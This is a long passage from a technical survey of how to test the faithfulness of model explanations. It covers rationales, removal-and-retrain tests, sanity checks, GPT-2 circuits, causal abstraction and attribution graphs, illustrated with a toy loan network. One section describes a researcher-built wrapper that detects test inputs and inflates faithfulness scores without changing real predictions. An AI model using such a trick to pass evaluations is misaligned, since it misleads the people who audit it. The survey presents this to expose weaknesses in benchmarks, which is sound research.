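Jacovi and Goldberg proposed reversing the order, in a scheme called predict-select-verify. The predictor first classifies the full text. A selector then looks for a part of the text that supports the result, and the predictor runs again on that part alone to verify that it gives the same class. Since the decision comes first, the selector can't influence it. The scheme also avoids the loss of accuracy that restricting a predictor to selected words can cause. Across the datasets and methods they compared, that restriction increased errors by between 0% and 199%.

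Verification works well when the "both" network refuses the applicant with both marks. With a clean record as the reference, neither mark passes alone, so the rationale has to contain both. Verification can fail for approvals. Suppose the "both" network lends to a woman who missed a payment but has little debt. The network also approves when given only the missed payment or an empty rationale, so either passes as evidence for lending to her, even though the missed payment is the one fact that counted against her.

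Similarly, in the film review, "disappointed" passes verification if it produces a negative prediction by itself, even when "Iran" caused the prediction on the full text. Jacovi and Goldberg accept that the highlighted text did not cause the decision and need not include all the evidence. They also cite earlier experiments in which surprisingly small remnants of a text reproduced a model's prediction.

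A verified rationale can also omit an equally good one. When the "either" network refuses the applicant with both marks, for example, the missed payment is enough to explain the refusal, but so is the other mark. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025) measures faithfulness by the harmonic mean of sufficiency and necessity, which is zero if either is zero. The missed payment would score zero on such a measure because it is sufficient but not necessary. The paper proves that minimal explanations that preserve the class can score zero even on simple tasks.

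Choosing evidence to fit a prediction can also make the prediction look more certain than it is. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023), in *Don't be fooled*, imagine a model that gives a patient a 52% chance of dying. If the highlights in the clinical notes support only that outcome, a busy clinician will miss the passages that suggest the patient will survive.

Jacovi and Goldberg's fuller version explains why the model chose one class rather than another. In one example, their classifier labelled a business story about faulty Siemens phones as science and technology. When the headline was removed, the classifier labelled the story as business, and adding back any one of "Siemens", "Cell" or "Users" restored the error. A developer learns much more from these words than from a fragment that merely gets the same label, because these words changed the label.

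### What "faithful by construction" guarantees

In a system that selects first, let S be the set of selected features. The design guarantees that the output stays the same if the selector still selects S and the values in S don't change. But changing an unselected feature may change what the selector selects. The rationale is a guaranteed sufficient set if the selector would select S again for every input with the same values on S. In the bank's system, "low debt" meets this condition and "missed payment" doesn't. To test a rationale, an auditor therefore has to change the unselected features and rerun the whole system, since rerunning the predictor alone will always confirm the rationale.

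Another possibility is to restrict the selector to summarising the text without any access to the task. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest this, but in 2021 they knew of no system that worked this way. Separate training, as in Jain and colleagues' version, doesn't remove that access, because the ranking comes from a classifier trained on the same labels.

A selector with a rule simple enough to publish would also help. The bank's selector, for example, passes on a fact in the applicant's favour if there is one. An applicant who knows this rule and receives the rationale "missed payment" can work out that her debt counted against her as well. When the selector is a large neural network, the bank has no such rule to give her, and the selector's choice of rationale needs explaining as much as the refusal does.

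## What tests that remove parts of the input measure, and why they disagree

An auditor can test a rationale for the bank's loan networks by changing facts in a file and rerunning the system, because a real applicant might submit any of the altered files. This kind of test is harder to interpret for texts and photographs. A film review without its adjectives, or a photograph with most of its pixels painted grey, is unlike anything in the classifier's training data, and researchers call such inputs off-distribution. If the classifier's confidence falls on one of them, the missing part may have supported the prediction, or the classifier may only be reacting to how unusual the input is.

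Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much of the fall in accuracy the damage itself can cause. They took a ResNet-50 that classified 76.68% of ImageNet test photographs correctly and replaced 90% of the pixels in every photograph with the average colour, choosing the pixels at random rather than by any explanation. Accuracy fell to 0.5%. New networks trained on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels still held most of the information needed for the task, but the original network couldn't use it.

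### What determines the response to a gap

Suppose the bank codes a deleted entry as −1, a value that appeared in neither loan network's training data. For the applicant with both a missed payment (A) and a debt (B), deleting the debt gives A = 1, B = −1. Both hidden units are then 0, so the "either" network's score is 0 and it grants the loan. The missed payment's sufficiency score is now 1, the worst possible for a real applicant's file, whereas it was a perfect 0 with a clean record as the reference.

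Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, think the usual complaint about such inputs needs a better argument. For a single trained model, replacing the words clearly causes the drop in confidence, since nothing else changed. But people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from its data, and the data contain no masked texts. The size of the drop therefore depends heavily on the model's random starting weights and its designers' choices. Hase and colleagues imagine a model that learns to classify single words as positive or negative. Masking the word leaves only the mask symbol, which never occurred in training, yet every explanation of the model would depend on its response to that symbol.

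The two versions of the "either" network give the same score as each other to every possible applicant, but when both entries are deleted (A = B = −1), the original network's score is 0 and the one-unit version's is −2. The comprehensiveness score of the whole file is therefore 1 for the original and 3 for the one-unit version, a difference that comes entirely from how the two networks score the deleted input.

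The results also depend on how words are removed. Hase and colleagues deleted random words from two text datasets in five ways and compared the accuracy of ordinary models on the altered text. The two methods that reduced accuracy least were replacing the words with the mask symbol and blocking the model's attention to them. Setting the numbers that represent a word to zero reduced accuracy by up to 10.45 percentage points more than using the mask symbol. Averaging over plausible substitutes from another language model was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method.

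### Removing features and retraining

Hooker and colleagues' remedy is ROAR ("remove and retrain"). For each explanation method, they ranked the pixels of every training and test photograph and replaced the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% with the average colour. They trained a ResNet-50 from scratch on the altered training photographs, five times for each setting, and measured its accuracy on the altered test set. A good ranking should put the useful pixels first, so replacing its top pixels should lower accuracy more than replacing randomly ranked ones.

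By this standard, three popular methods did worse than a random ranking at every level of removal, on all three photograph collections tested. The three methods were plain gradients, integrated gradients (which add up gradients along a path from a reference image to the actual one) and guided backpropagation (which ignores negative signals as it traces the output back to the pixels). All of them had seemed to work when the network was not retrained. Two other methods did far better than random. Both combine the results from 15 noisy copies of the image, one by averaging their squares and the other by taking their variance.

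An artificial dataset shows why retraining changes the result. Hooker and colleagues gave a linear model 16 features, only four of them informative, and removed the useless ones first, as the worst possible ranking would. Accuracy fell quickly when they didn't retrain the model, which made that ranking look good. When they did retrain it, accuracy stayed level until they had removed 75% of the features and began removing the informative ones.

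One objection to retraining is that it tests a different network from the one whose prediction needs explaining. Hooker and colleagues accept this, but argue that if accuracy falls even after retraining, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network as well. The fall in accuracy is reasonable evidence that the pixels were useful for the task, but weaker evidence that the original network used them, since it may have ignored some of the information available to it.

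The opposite error can also occur. Suppose the bank's files contain two copies of the payment record and its network reads only one. A faithful explanation names that copy. But if the bank deletes it and trains a new network, the new one will read the other copy, accuracy won't change, and the explanation will look worthless.

Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021) addressed this redundancy in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* by recomputing the ranking after each round of removal and retraining. In "The movie is great. I really liked it", masking "great" leaves enough to tell that the review is positive. A faithful ranking of the retrained model's inputs should then put "liked" near the top, so the next round removes it. On Hooker and colleagues' artificial data, this version matched the correct order of removal exactly.

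They used it to compare four ways of ranking words on eight datasets. A score of 0 meant no better than random, and 100 meant that the first removal lowered performance as much as masking the whole text. Integrated gradients scored −13.9 for a recurrent network that judged whether one sentence follows from another, and 56.7 for RoBERTa on the same task. Attention, which Jain and Wallace had found inadequate, was among the best rankings for recurrent networks on all but one dataset. So a method's reputation on one model is a poor guide to its faithfulness on another. Since each score averages over retrained models, it describes a kind of network on a kind of task, and an applicant can't use it to check the explanation of her own refusal.

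Retraining also introduces new clues. If a ranking picks out "bad" in negative reviews and the experimenter masks it there, the word remains only in positive reviews, where it now reveals the label. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) notes that in images, the positions of the missing pixels can serve as cues. Madsen and colleagues argued that such leaks can only make a ranking look less faithful than it is. But a ranking can also score better than it deserves for other reasons. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) processed finished heat maps without consulting the model or the data. This can't add information about the model, yet it often improved the ROAR scores. They traced the gains to blurriness, as blurrier masks tended to score better on three image datasets.

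### Training one model to accept gaps

Preparing the first network for the test avoids the need for a second. For every training text, Hase and colleagues added a copy with most of its words removed at random, keeping the original label. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 points over six datasets but raised accuracy on texts with missing words by up to 22.9 points. It also almost eliminated the differences between removal methods.

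The faithfulness scores changed a lot. The table lists them, in percentage points, for BERT on the sentence-inference dataset SNLI. "Random search" tries random sets of words and keeps the one with the best score. "Local search" makes small changes to a set to improve its score.

| Method | Sufficiency (low is good), ordinary training | Sufficiency, trained with gaps | Comprehensiveness (high is good), ordinary training | Comprehensiveness, trained with gaps |
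|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 20.0 | 27.1 | 82.2 | 75.3 |
| Anchors | 11.9 | 31.0 | 55.7 | 48.9 |
| Random search | −1.5 | 15.4 | 87.4 | 84.6 |
| Local search | −1.7 | 14.2 | 88.0 | 86.2 |

Anchors scores higher than LIME on sufficiency for the ordinary model but lower for the model trained on inputs with gaps. The search methods' near-perfect sufficiency scores also disappear for the model trained with gaps. Hase and colleagues explain that a set of words that pushes confidence to 0 or 1 is easier to find when the model wasn't trained on fragments. They warn against choosing ordinary models on the grounds that such models seem "more easily explained".

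Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, took the same idea further. They masked anywhere from none to all of the words in half of each training batch and left the other half intact. On 16 datasets, RoBERTa lost no accuracy on complete texts, though some runs on two synthetic tasks were unstable. When every word was masked, ordinarily trained models did worse than a rule that always predicts the most common class, a clear sign that the masks disrupted their predictions. Models trained with masking matched that rule. A statistical test of the models' internal activations also found no general sign that masked texts were unfamiliar, although such a test can't prove that no problem exists.

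With this training, methods that work by masking words were consistently the most faithful by the removal test. This is expected, because the training suits these methods and one of them searches directly for the best score. Madsen and colleagues couldn't check whether the training itself made explanations more faithful, because the test is invalid for models without that training.

The bank can test the same model it uses, which retraining after removal doesn't allow, but only if it trains that model with gaps from the start. Training a network already in service this way creates a different network, so the test would again examine a model other than the one that made the original predictions.

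Teaching a model to handle gaps makes its response to a missing feature meaningful instead of arbitrary, but that response depends partly on the population in the training data. Suppose a network in the loan example learns the "both" rule from complete files and from files with gaps, and is then given a missed payment and an unknown debt. If the four kinds of applicant are equally common in the training data, half of those with a missed payment are refused, so the network's best guess is ½. If everyone with a missed payment also has high debt, the best guess is 1, and the missed payment looks fully sufficient for refusal, even though the rule for complete files is the same in both cases.

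### Randomising the weights

Another check changes the model instead of the input. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output backwards, and compared the heat maps before and after. If a heat map hardly changes, it can't depend much on what the network learned. Guided backpropagation did badly because its maps still traced the outlines of objects after the upper layers were randomized. GradCAM, which combines gradients with the activations of a late layer, passed, according to *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021).

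Passing shows little about a method, since one that draws fresh random numbers for every heat map would pass easily. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023) showed that uninformative maps can get high scores. They also showed that strong activations in the lower layers tend to keep influencing the output after the layers above are randomised, so even a good explanation should change only to a limited extent.

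A correct method can seem to fail the check, as the loan networks show. Replacing the "either" network's output weights, 1 and −1, with 0 and 1 turns it into the "both" network. For the applicant with both marks, the Shapley values are ½ and ½ before and after, even though the calculation is exact each time. For an applicant with only a missed payment, the values would change from 1 and 0 to 0 and 0. The check therefore needs many inputs, and it works best for catching methods that ignore the model. Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, left it out of their benchmark because they consider it more useful for deep networks than for the simpler models they studied.

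### Raising the scores without better explanations

The most damaging result for removal tests is that their scores can be deliberately improved without changing a model's predictions or explanations for ordinary texts. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia and colleagues greatly raised models' comprehensiveness scores this way, and usually improved their sufficiency scores too.

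They put a wrapper around an existing classifier. Its main part is a trained detector that recognises whether a text is complete, consists only of a rationale, or has had its rationale removed. This is easy because the three look so different. The wrapper passes complete texts to the original classifier. If it detects only a rationale for some class, it reports a confidence of 1 in that class, and if it detects a text with that rationale removed, it reports a confidence of 0. The rationale then seems both sufficient and necessary for the prediction.

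On film reviews, the comprehensiveness score of attention rose from 0.18 to 0.89 and that of LIME from 0.38 to 0.82, while the classifier's F1 score stayed at 92.4%. The score for words highlighted at random rose from 0.01 to 0.65, well above LIME's score without the trick. Sufficiency had less room to improve, because the classifier was already 85.8% confident on average when given only the rationale. On a dataset of yes-or-no questions, LIME's comprehensiveness score minus its sufficiency score reached 1, the highest possible value.

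The scores do reflect how the wrapped system responds to fragments, but that behaviour needn't have anything to do with its reasons for classifying a complete text. The trick also works only if a detector can recognise the test inputs. If an auditor of the loan networks replaces entries with those of a clean record, every altered file could belong to a real applicant, so a wrapper could raise the scores only by changing real decisions. Realistic replacements, where they are available, therefore protect the test against manipulation as well as confusion.

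### The choices inside a test

Suppose every altered input were realistic and nobody cheated. The tests would still disagree, and Shanklin and colleagues set out to explain why. They write each test in the same form:

faithfulness of e = 𝒜 [ℓ(ω)], with ω drawn from ν

Here e is the explanation, and ν determines which altered inputs to compare with the original. The rule ℓ assesses the model's response in each comparison ω, and 𝒜 combines the assessments into one number. Comprehensiveness uses only one comparison, with the rationale removed, and assesses it by the drop in the score, so there is nothing to combine. Shanklin and colleagues rewrote eight published tests in this form without changing how each ranks explanations, and sorted them into three families.

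| Family | Test | Altered inputs | Response that counts in the explanation's favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correspondence | Infidelity | Random changes to the input | The attribution predicts the change in score |
| Correspondence | Faithfulness correlation | Random sets of features replaced | Sets with larger attributions cause larger drops |
| Dependence | Comprehensiveness | Rationale removed | Large drop |
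| Dependence | Area over the perturbation curve | Top-ranked features disturbed, more at each step | Large average drop |
| Dependence | Prediction gap on important features | Noise added to top-ranked features | Large change in either direction |
| Retained support | Sufficiency | Only the rationale kept | Score stays high |
| Retained support | Insertion | Top-ranked pixels restored to a blurred image | Score recovers early |
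| Retained support | Prediction gap on unimportant features | Noise added to the other features | Little change |

Faithfulness correlation combines its comparisons with a correlation, while the others average them. ROAR doesn't fit the scheme because it changes the model as well as the input.

### A reversal with three facts

The proof by Shanklin and colleagues that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can reverse one another's rankings uses four features, but three are enough. Suppose the bank adds a third fact, C, which is 1 for a short credit history, and uses a new refusal score:

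score = 2A + 4BC

A missed payment adds 2 points. High debt and a short history add 4 points together, but neither adds any alone. An applicant with all three marks scores 6. If removing a mark means replacing it with its value in a clean record, removing her missed payment lowers the score by 2, and removing either of the other marks lowers it by 4.

The table compares three attributions for her. Infidelity is the average squared difference between these drops and the numbers in the attribution. The other two tests treat the feature with the largest number as the rationale.

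| Attribution for A, B, C | Rationale | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency score (low is good) | Comprehensiveness score (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P: 2, 7, 4 | B | 3 | 6 | 4 |
| Q: 8, 4, 4 | A | 12 | 4 | 2 |
| T: 2, 13, 4 | B | 27 | 6 | 4 |

Sufficiency ranks Q above P, because the missed payment adds points by itself and the debt doesn't. Comprehensiveness and infidelity both rank P above Q. But comprehensiveness ranks T above Q, because it ignores the size of the numbers, and infidelity reverses that order. Each pair of tests therefore ranks some pair of explanations in opposite orders. This conflict doesn't come from a strange model, since another mark never lowers the score.

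*DeepFaith* (Guo, Ding and colleagues, 2025) proves that a single attribution can be optimal on ten faithfulness measures at once, assuming that an attribution exists whose sums rank every set of features by the effect of removing it. The researchers trained a network to approximate this optimal attribution, and its explanations had the best overall scores of all the methods compared over 12 tasks.

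For the three-fact score, no such attribution exists. Removing C has a larger effect than removing A (4 against 2), so C must get a larger number than A. But removing A and B together has a larger effect than removing B and C together (6 against 4), so A must get a larger number than C. The theorem doesn't apply when interactions between features break its assumption. An explanation can still score well on average across ten tests, but that average doesn't show which explanation is right when the tests conflict.

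### Noisy tests, a contested idea or an unfinished definition

Measurement error explains only part of the disagreement between these tests. Off-distribution inputs do cause errors that better measurement could reduce. But the figures for the three-fact score are exact, since they involve no sampling and no unrealistic file, and they still disagree. Shanklin and colleagues argue this in general. Their versions of the eight tests reproduce the originals' rankings exactly, so the tests differ in the quantity they define.

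Shanklin and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is one requirement, which remains incomplete until someone specifies what the explanation claims. They argue against the view that it is a contested concept, like fairness, whose meaning people dispute, because all eight tests judge accuracy by the model's scores for the original input and for altered ones. An explanation can be accurate only if it makes a definite claim. A bare rationale has two possible readings, and an attribution's numbers could be predictions about single changes or just a ranking, so neither makes a definite claim by itself. Once the bank says which meaning it intends, the matching test gives a definite answer.

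This argument works well against the claim that the tests are merely noisy. It is less conclusive against the claim that faithfulness is contested, because the framework includes only tests that compare a model's scores on different inputs. Someone who thinks an explanation must match the network's internal steps rejects that standard, and Shanklin and colleagues give this position as an example of a rival conception. They found agreement on the standard partly because they studied tests that share it. However, they limit their conclusion to attributions and rationales, and for those it is persuasive.

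The choice of reference input may be part of the claim in some cases and part of its measurement in others. If the bank means "compared with someone we would have accepted", the reference is part of the claim. If the bank only needs some way to delete a word, the choice of mask is a technical matter and a possible source of error.

### When attributions do no better than guessing

Once we specify the claim we want to test, we may find that an explanation provides no evidence about it. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a result of this kind for attributions that are complete and linear. An attribution is complete if its numbers add up to the difference between the model's output and a reference output, and linear if the attribution for the sum of two models is the sum of their attributions. SHAP and integrated gradients have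 both properties. Suppose someone uses such an attribution to decide how the model behaves near the input, for example whether a little more income would raise the score. If the model could be any member of a moderately rich class, which includes most neural networks, then in the worst case they can do no better than guess.

If income is a model's only input, completeness requires its attribution to equal the score at the applicant's income minus the score at the reference income. This difference doesn't determine the shape of the curve between or beyond those two incomes, so two models can have the same attribution even if the score is rising at the applicant's income in one and falling in the other.

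The theorem concerns what can happen across a class of models, so it doesn't show that attributions are uninformative about every model. If a model is known to be linear, one could work out its slope from the same numbers. But a bank that uses a neural network can't assume its model is linear. Bilodeau and colleagues found that querying the model repeatedly can answer a precisely stated question better than many elaborate attribution methods.

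## Faithfulness to the computation inside the network

The kind of queries Bilodeau and colleagues recommend can't distinguish the two versions of the "either" network, because the two versions agree on every applicant's score. To find out how a network reaches its score, researchers have to look inside it. A list of active units doesn't show what difference each unit made, but researchers can find out by changing a unit's activation and seeing how the output changes.

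### Changing an activation

Researchers usually take the new value from another input. They run the network on one input (the base), replace an activation with its value on a second input (the source), and let the rest of the network run from there. They call this an interchange intervention, or activation patching. The table shows the effect of patching on the score of the applicant with both marks, whose activations are u1 = 2 and u2 = 1 in both networks.

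| Change | "Either" score | "Both" score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| u1 gets its clean-record value, 0 | −1 | 1 |
| u2 gets its clean-record value, 0 | 2 | 0 |
| u1 gets its one-mark value, 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both units get their one-mark values, 1 and 0 | 1 | 0 |

The two networks have identical activations, but they respond differently to interventions. In the "both" network, u2 alone produces the refusal and u1 has no effect. In the "either" network, u1 produces the refusal and u2 lowers the score.

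Finding information in a unit doesn't show that the network uses it, as Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) argue in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*. A probe, a small model trained to read information from activations, would always recover the correct number of marks from u1 in the "both" network, even though u1 has no effect on that network's decisions. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) explain in *Mechanistic?* that "mechanistic interpretability" in its narrow technical sense requires causal evidence, although many researchers now use the term for any inspection of a model's internals.

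Interventions can mislead too. Setting u1 to its one-mark value lowers the "either" network's score to 0, which means a loan, even though this network refuses everyone with one mark. The intervention has created a combination, u1 = 1 and u2 = 1, that no applicant's file can produce, the internal counterpart of an off-distribution input. The result correctly shows how the output responds to u1, but the bank can't infer from it that the applicant would have got the loan with one mark fewer. Only the last row, where both units change together, corresponds to removing a mark from her file.

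### Three criteria for a circuit

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) used interventions to find and test a circuit in the language model GPT-2 small. The model should continue the text "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". On average, it scored the right name 3.56 higher than the wrong one in such sentences.

The model has 144 attention heads, components that move information between words. The proposed circuit uses 26 of them, each at particular positions in the sentence. Some detect that "John" has appeared twice, others steer attention away from the repeated name, and a third group copies the remaining name to the output. To test the circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of each head outside it with that head's average output over similar sentences with three different names. This average keeps what the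 sentences have in common, such as that a name comes next, but doesn't indicate which name to choose.

They set three criteria. In the table, F is the average lead of the right name over the wrong one, M is the whole model, C is the circuit, and C∖K is the circuit without K, a set of its parts.

| Criterion | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Faithfulness | \|F(M) − F(C)\| is small |
| Completeness | \|F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)\| is small for every K |
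| Minimality | For each part v of C, there is some K for which \|F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)\| is large |

The first criterion uses "faithfulness" in a narrow sense, agreement between the circuit's output and the model's. The second is needed because a model can contain a spare mechanism. Consider a third version of the "either" network, in which one hidden unit feeds into the other:

v1 = max(0, A)

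v2 = max(0, B − v1)

score = v1 + v2

For the applicant with both marks, v1 = 1 and v2 = 0. A circuit that contains only v1 gives her the correct score, so it looks faithful. But if v1 is fixed at 0 in the full network, v2 rises to 1 and the output is still a refusal. The circuit gives 0 under the same change, so it is incomplete. Adding v2 makes it complete and keeps it minimal, because each unit affects the score when the other is removed.

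GPT-2 small has backup mechanisms of this kind. When Wang and colleagues removed all the heads that normally copy the name, the right name's lead fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. The researchers added these backup heads to the circuit.

The finished circuit achieved 87% of the full model's lead. Every head in it passed the minimality test, though some accounted for only about 1% of the lead. The circuit did less well on completeness. Removing random sets of heads, or whole groups with the same function, affected both similarly, but a deliberate search found sets whose removal left the leads of the circuit and the model up to 3.09 apart, or 87% of the original lead. A simpler circuit without the backup heads matched the full model's lead more closely than the finished one did, so using the first criterion alone would have meant choosing the less complete circuit.

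Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to design inputs that should make the model fail. If the model finds the answer by rejecting the repeated name, repeating the other name too should cause errors. They added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", and the model preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, the figure was 0.4%. They admit that someone could have thought of these inputs without the circuit, but the experiment still tests a prediction about new inputs.

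Spare mechanisms make a single prediction harder to explain. In the third version of the "either" network, "refused because of the missed payment" correctly describes the steps, since the debt unit was inactive. But as with the original network, clearing the missed payment alone would not get the applicant the loan.

### How the score depends on the method of removal

Removing part of a network requires a replacement value, just as removing part of an input does. For example, we can keep u1 and remove u2 in the original "either" network. If the four possible applicants are equally common, the full network's average score is 0.75. The table shows the results for three replacement values for u2.

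| Value given to u2 | Clean record | One mark | Both marks | Average | Share of full network's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, as for a clean record | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 133% |
| 0.25, its average | −0.25 | 0.75 | 1.75 | 0.75 | 100% |
| 1, as for both marks | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0% |

The same circuit scores 0%, 100% or 133% for faithfulness, depending on the replacement. The replacement that yields 100% doesn't give any applicant exactly the right score, but the errors cancel out in the average.

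Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found the same sensitivity in real circuits. They retested the GPT-2 circuit, changing one choice at a time. Cutting individual connections instead of whole heads raised the score substantially. Replacing activations with those from another sentence, instead of with an average, lowered it, as did removing heads at every word position. Some combinations gave scores below 0% and others above 100%. The seven earlier studies they reviewed had each used a different method.

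Circuits built from learned features instead of attention heads can also score far from 100%. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports one circuit whose effect was 3.48 times the full model's, and another, in a different model, that had only 7% of that model's effect. Adding more features moved the scores slowly and unevenly towards 100%.

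Part of this variation arises because researchers who choose different replacement values are asking different contrastive questions. If they set the removed parts to zero, the circuit must include whatever makes GPT-2 output a name rather than some other word. If they use the parts' average values over sentences that also call for a name, the circuit only has to account for why GPT-2 outputs "Mary" rather than "John".

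Miller and colleagues confirmed this in tiny models built from known programs. One connection carried only information about word positions, which is the same for every input. It belonged to the correct circuit if removal meant setting activations to zero, but not if it meant substituting values from another input. When the researchers used substitution both to define the correct circuit and to search for it, all three automatic methods they tested found the circuit perfectly.

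Even with the method fixed, the GPT-2 circuit's faithfulness score varied widely between sentences, and a few scores were in the tens of thousands of percent. Miller and colleagues conclude that the circuit is faithful on average but not on many individual sentences, and they recommend also reporting the worst case. Someone who wants to explain one prediction has to test the circuit on that prediction.

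### Matching a network to an algorithm

A circuit shows which parts of a network produced a prediction, but people usually also want to know what those parts compute. Under the theory of causal abstraction, a simple algorithm explains the network if every intervention on the algorithm gives a result matching that of the corresponding intervention on the network.

Geiger, Lu and colleagues illustrate the test with a network that adds three numbers. The network might add the first two and then add the third to the subtotal. If this algorithm runs on 1, 2 and 3, but its subtotal is replaced with the one from 4, 5 and 6, it outputs 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. If a group of units in the network stores the subtotal, replacing their activations on 1, 2 and 3 with those from 4, 5 and 6 should make the network output 12 too.

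Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, state the general condition:

τ(L_{I←i}(x)) = H_{τ(I←i)}(τ(x))

Here L is the network, H is the algorithm, x is an input, and I←i is an intervention that sets some of the network's internal values, I, to i. The mapping τ translates the network's values and interventions into the algorithm's. Intervening on the network and then translating the result must give the same answer as translating first and then intervening on the algorithm. A perfect match requires this for every input and every intervention that τ can translate.

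The test can rule out an algorithm that makes all the right decisions. One such algorithm for the "either" network checks each mark separately, stores the two answers, and refuses if either is yes. If the base applicant has only a missed payment and the source applicant has only high debt, replacing the base's answer about the missed payment with the source's makes both answers no, and the algorithm grants the loan. But the network's hidden activations are (1, 0) for both applicants, so swapping any part of them changes nothing, and the network still refuses. The hidden layer therefore doesn't implement this algorithm.

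The second algorithm counts the marks and refuses if the count is at least one. If τ maps the activations (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 1) to counts of 0, 1 and 2, swapping the whole hidden layer always gives the same decision as swapping the count, so this algorithm passes.

A test may also fail because the researcher looked in the wrong place. Geiger, Wu and colleagues built a two-unit network that outputs yes only if both its inputs are yes. Each unit held a mixture of the two inputs, so swapping one unit's activation gave the wrong result, as if the network didn't store the inputs separately. Rotating the activations by 20 degrees separated the inputs, and when the researchers swapped along the rotated directions instead of swapping units, every swap gave the right result.

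Their method, distributed alignment search, learns such a rotation automatically. Its score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps for which the network and the algorithm give the same output. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) measures faithfulness by this share. The search reached 100% on a network that receives two pairs of objects and outputs "true" when the objects match in both pairs or in neither. The network computed the two comparisons as separate intermediate steps.

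It also reached 100% on a language model that judged whether one word implies another, as "dog" implies "mammal". A closer look at the second result showed that the model had stored the two words at that point, from which the relation could be worked out, but not the relation itself. So even with a perfect score, it can be unclear what a network has computed by a given stage.

For a single prediction, an average over thousands of swaps has the same weakness as an average circuit score. The share of swaps that succeed when this applicant's file is the base would be more relevant.

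### Attribution graphs

Two papers from the AI company Anthropic trace the steps behind one prediction at a time. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024.

The method starts by building a stand-in for the model that replaces its units with the features of a transcoder. Only a few features are active at once, and people can often label a feature from the texts that activate it. The stand-in for Haiku had 30 million features. The best stand-in for a smaller test model predicted the same next word as that model 50% of the time on texts where the model was right but not very confident.

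A stand-in that is wrong half the time can't explain a particular output, so it is corrected for each prompt. The correction adds error terms, which supply whatever the features failed to reproduce, and copies the original model's attention pattern, which determines how information moves between words. The corrected stand-in then matches the original exactly on that prompt.

An attribution graph shows how this corrected stand-in reaches its output. The nodes are the words of the prompt, the active features, the error terms and the possible outputs. The strength of the connection from a node s to a node t is

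A_{s→t} = a_s × w_{s→t}

where a_s is the activation of s and w is the weight between them. The contributions of u1 and u2 to the refusal score, +2 and −1, are products of the same kind. Since a full graph can have millions of connections, a program removes the less influential parts. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and loses about 20% of the behaviour explained. The researchers then group related features by hand.

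Lindsey and colleagues traced how Haiku completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". It also showed a direct path from Dallas to "Austin". The researchers checked the two-step route by intervening on Haiku itself. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features and led the model to name other state capitals. Replacing the Texas features with California features, taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, made it answer "Sacramento".

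These checks are essential because a stand-in can match the model's output exactly on one prompt without working the way the model does. Suppose a stand-in for the "either" network has a single feature that counts marks and uses the count as the score. For the applicant with both marks, it gives 2 instead of 1, so the researcher corrects the output with an error term of −1. If the debt is then removed while the error term stays fixed, the stand-in's score is 1 − 1 = 0, an approval, whereas the network's score is still 1, a refusal. Ameisen and colleagues call agreement under such changes "mechanistic faithfulness" and report that interventions were generally consistent with their graphs, with some deviations.

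But not every intervention is an independent check of the graph. In the Haiku experiments, the procedure held some activations at their altered values, which guaranteed that certain effects inside the model would match the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore put most weight on changes in the model's final output, such as the switch to "Sacramento".

Of the methods in this section, attribution graphs come closest to explaining why a model gave a particular output. But Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples are successes, and even these capture only a small fraction of what the model does. The graphs also don't show why attention moved information from one word to another. Someone asking about a particular decision can't choose an easier prompt, so for now the method is better suited to research than to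 giving every applicant an explanation. Researchers elsewhere can try it on models with public weights, using software Anthropic announced in *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025).

### When several inner explanations pass

The tests so far can reject a wrong explanation, but more than one explanation may pass them. In the "either" network, one can describe the hidden layer by its two units or by two rotated directions, one proportional to u1 − u2 and the other to u1 + u2.

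| Applicant | u1 | u2 | u1 − u2 | u1 + u2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean record | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One mark | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Both marks | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

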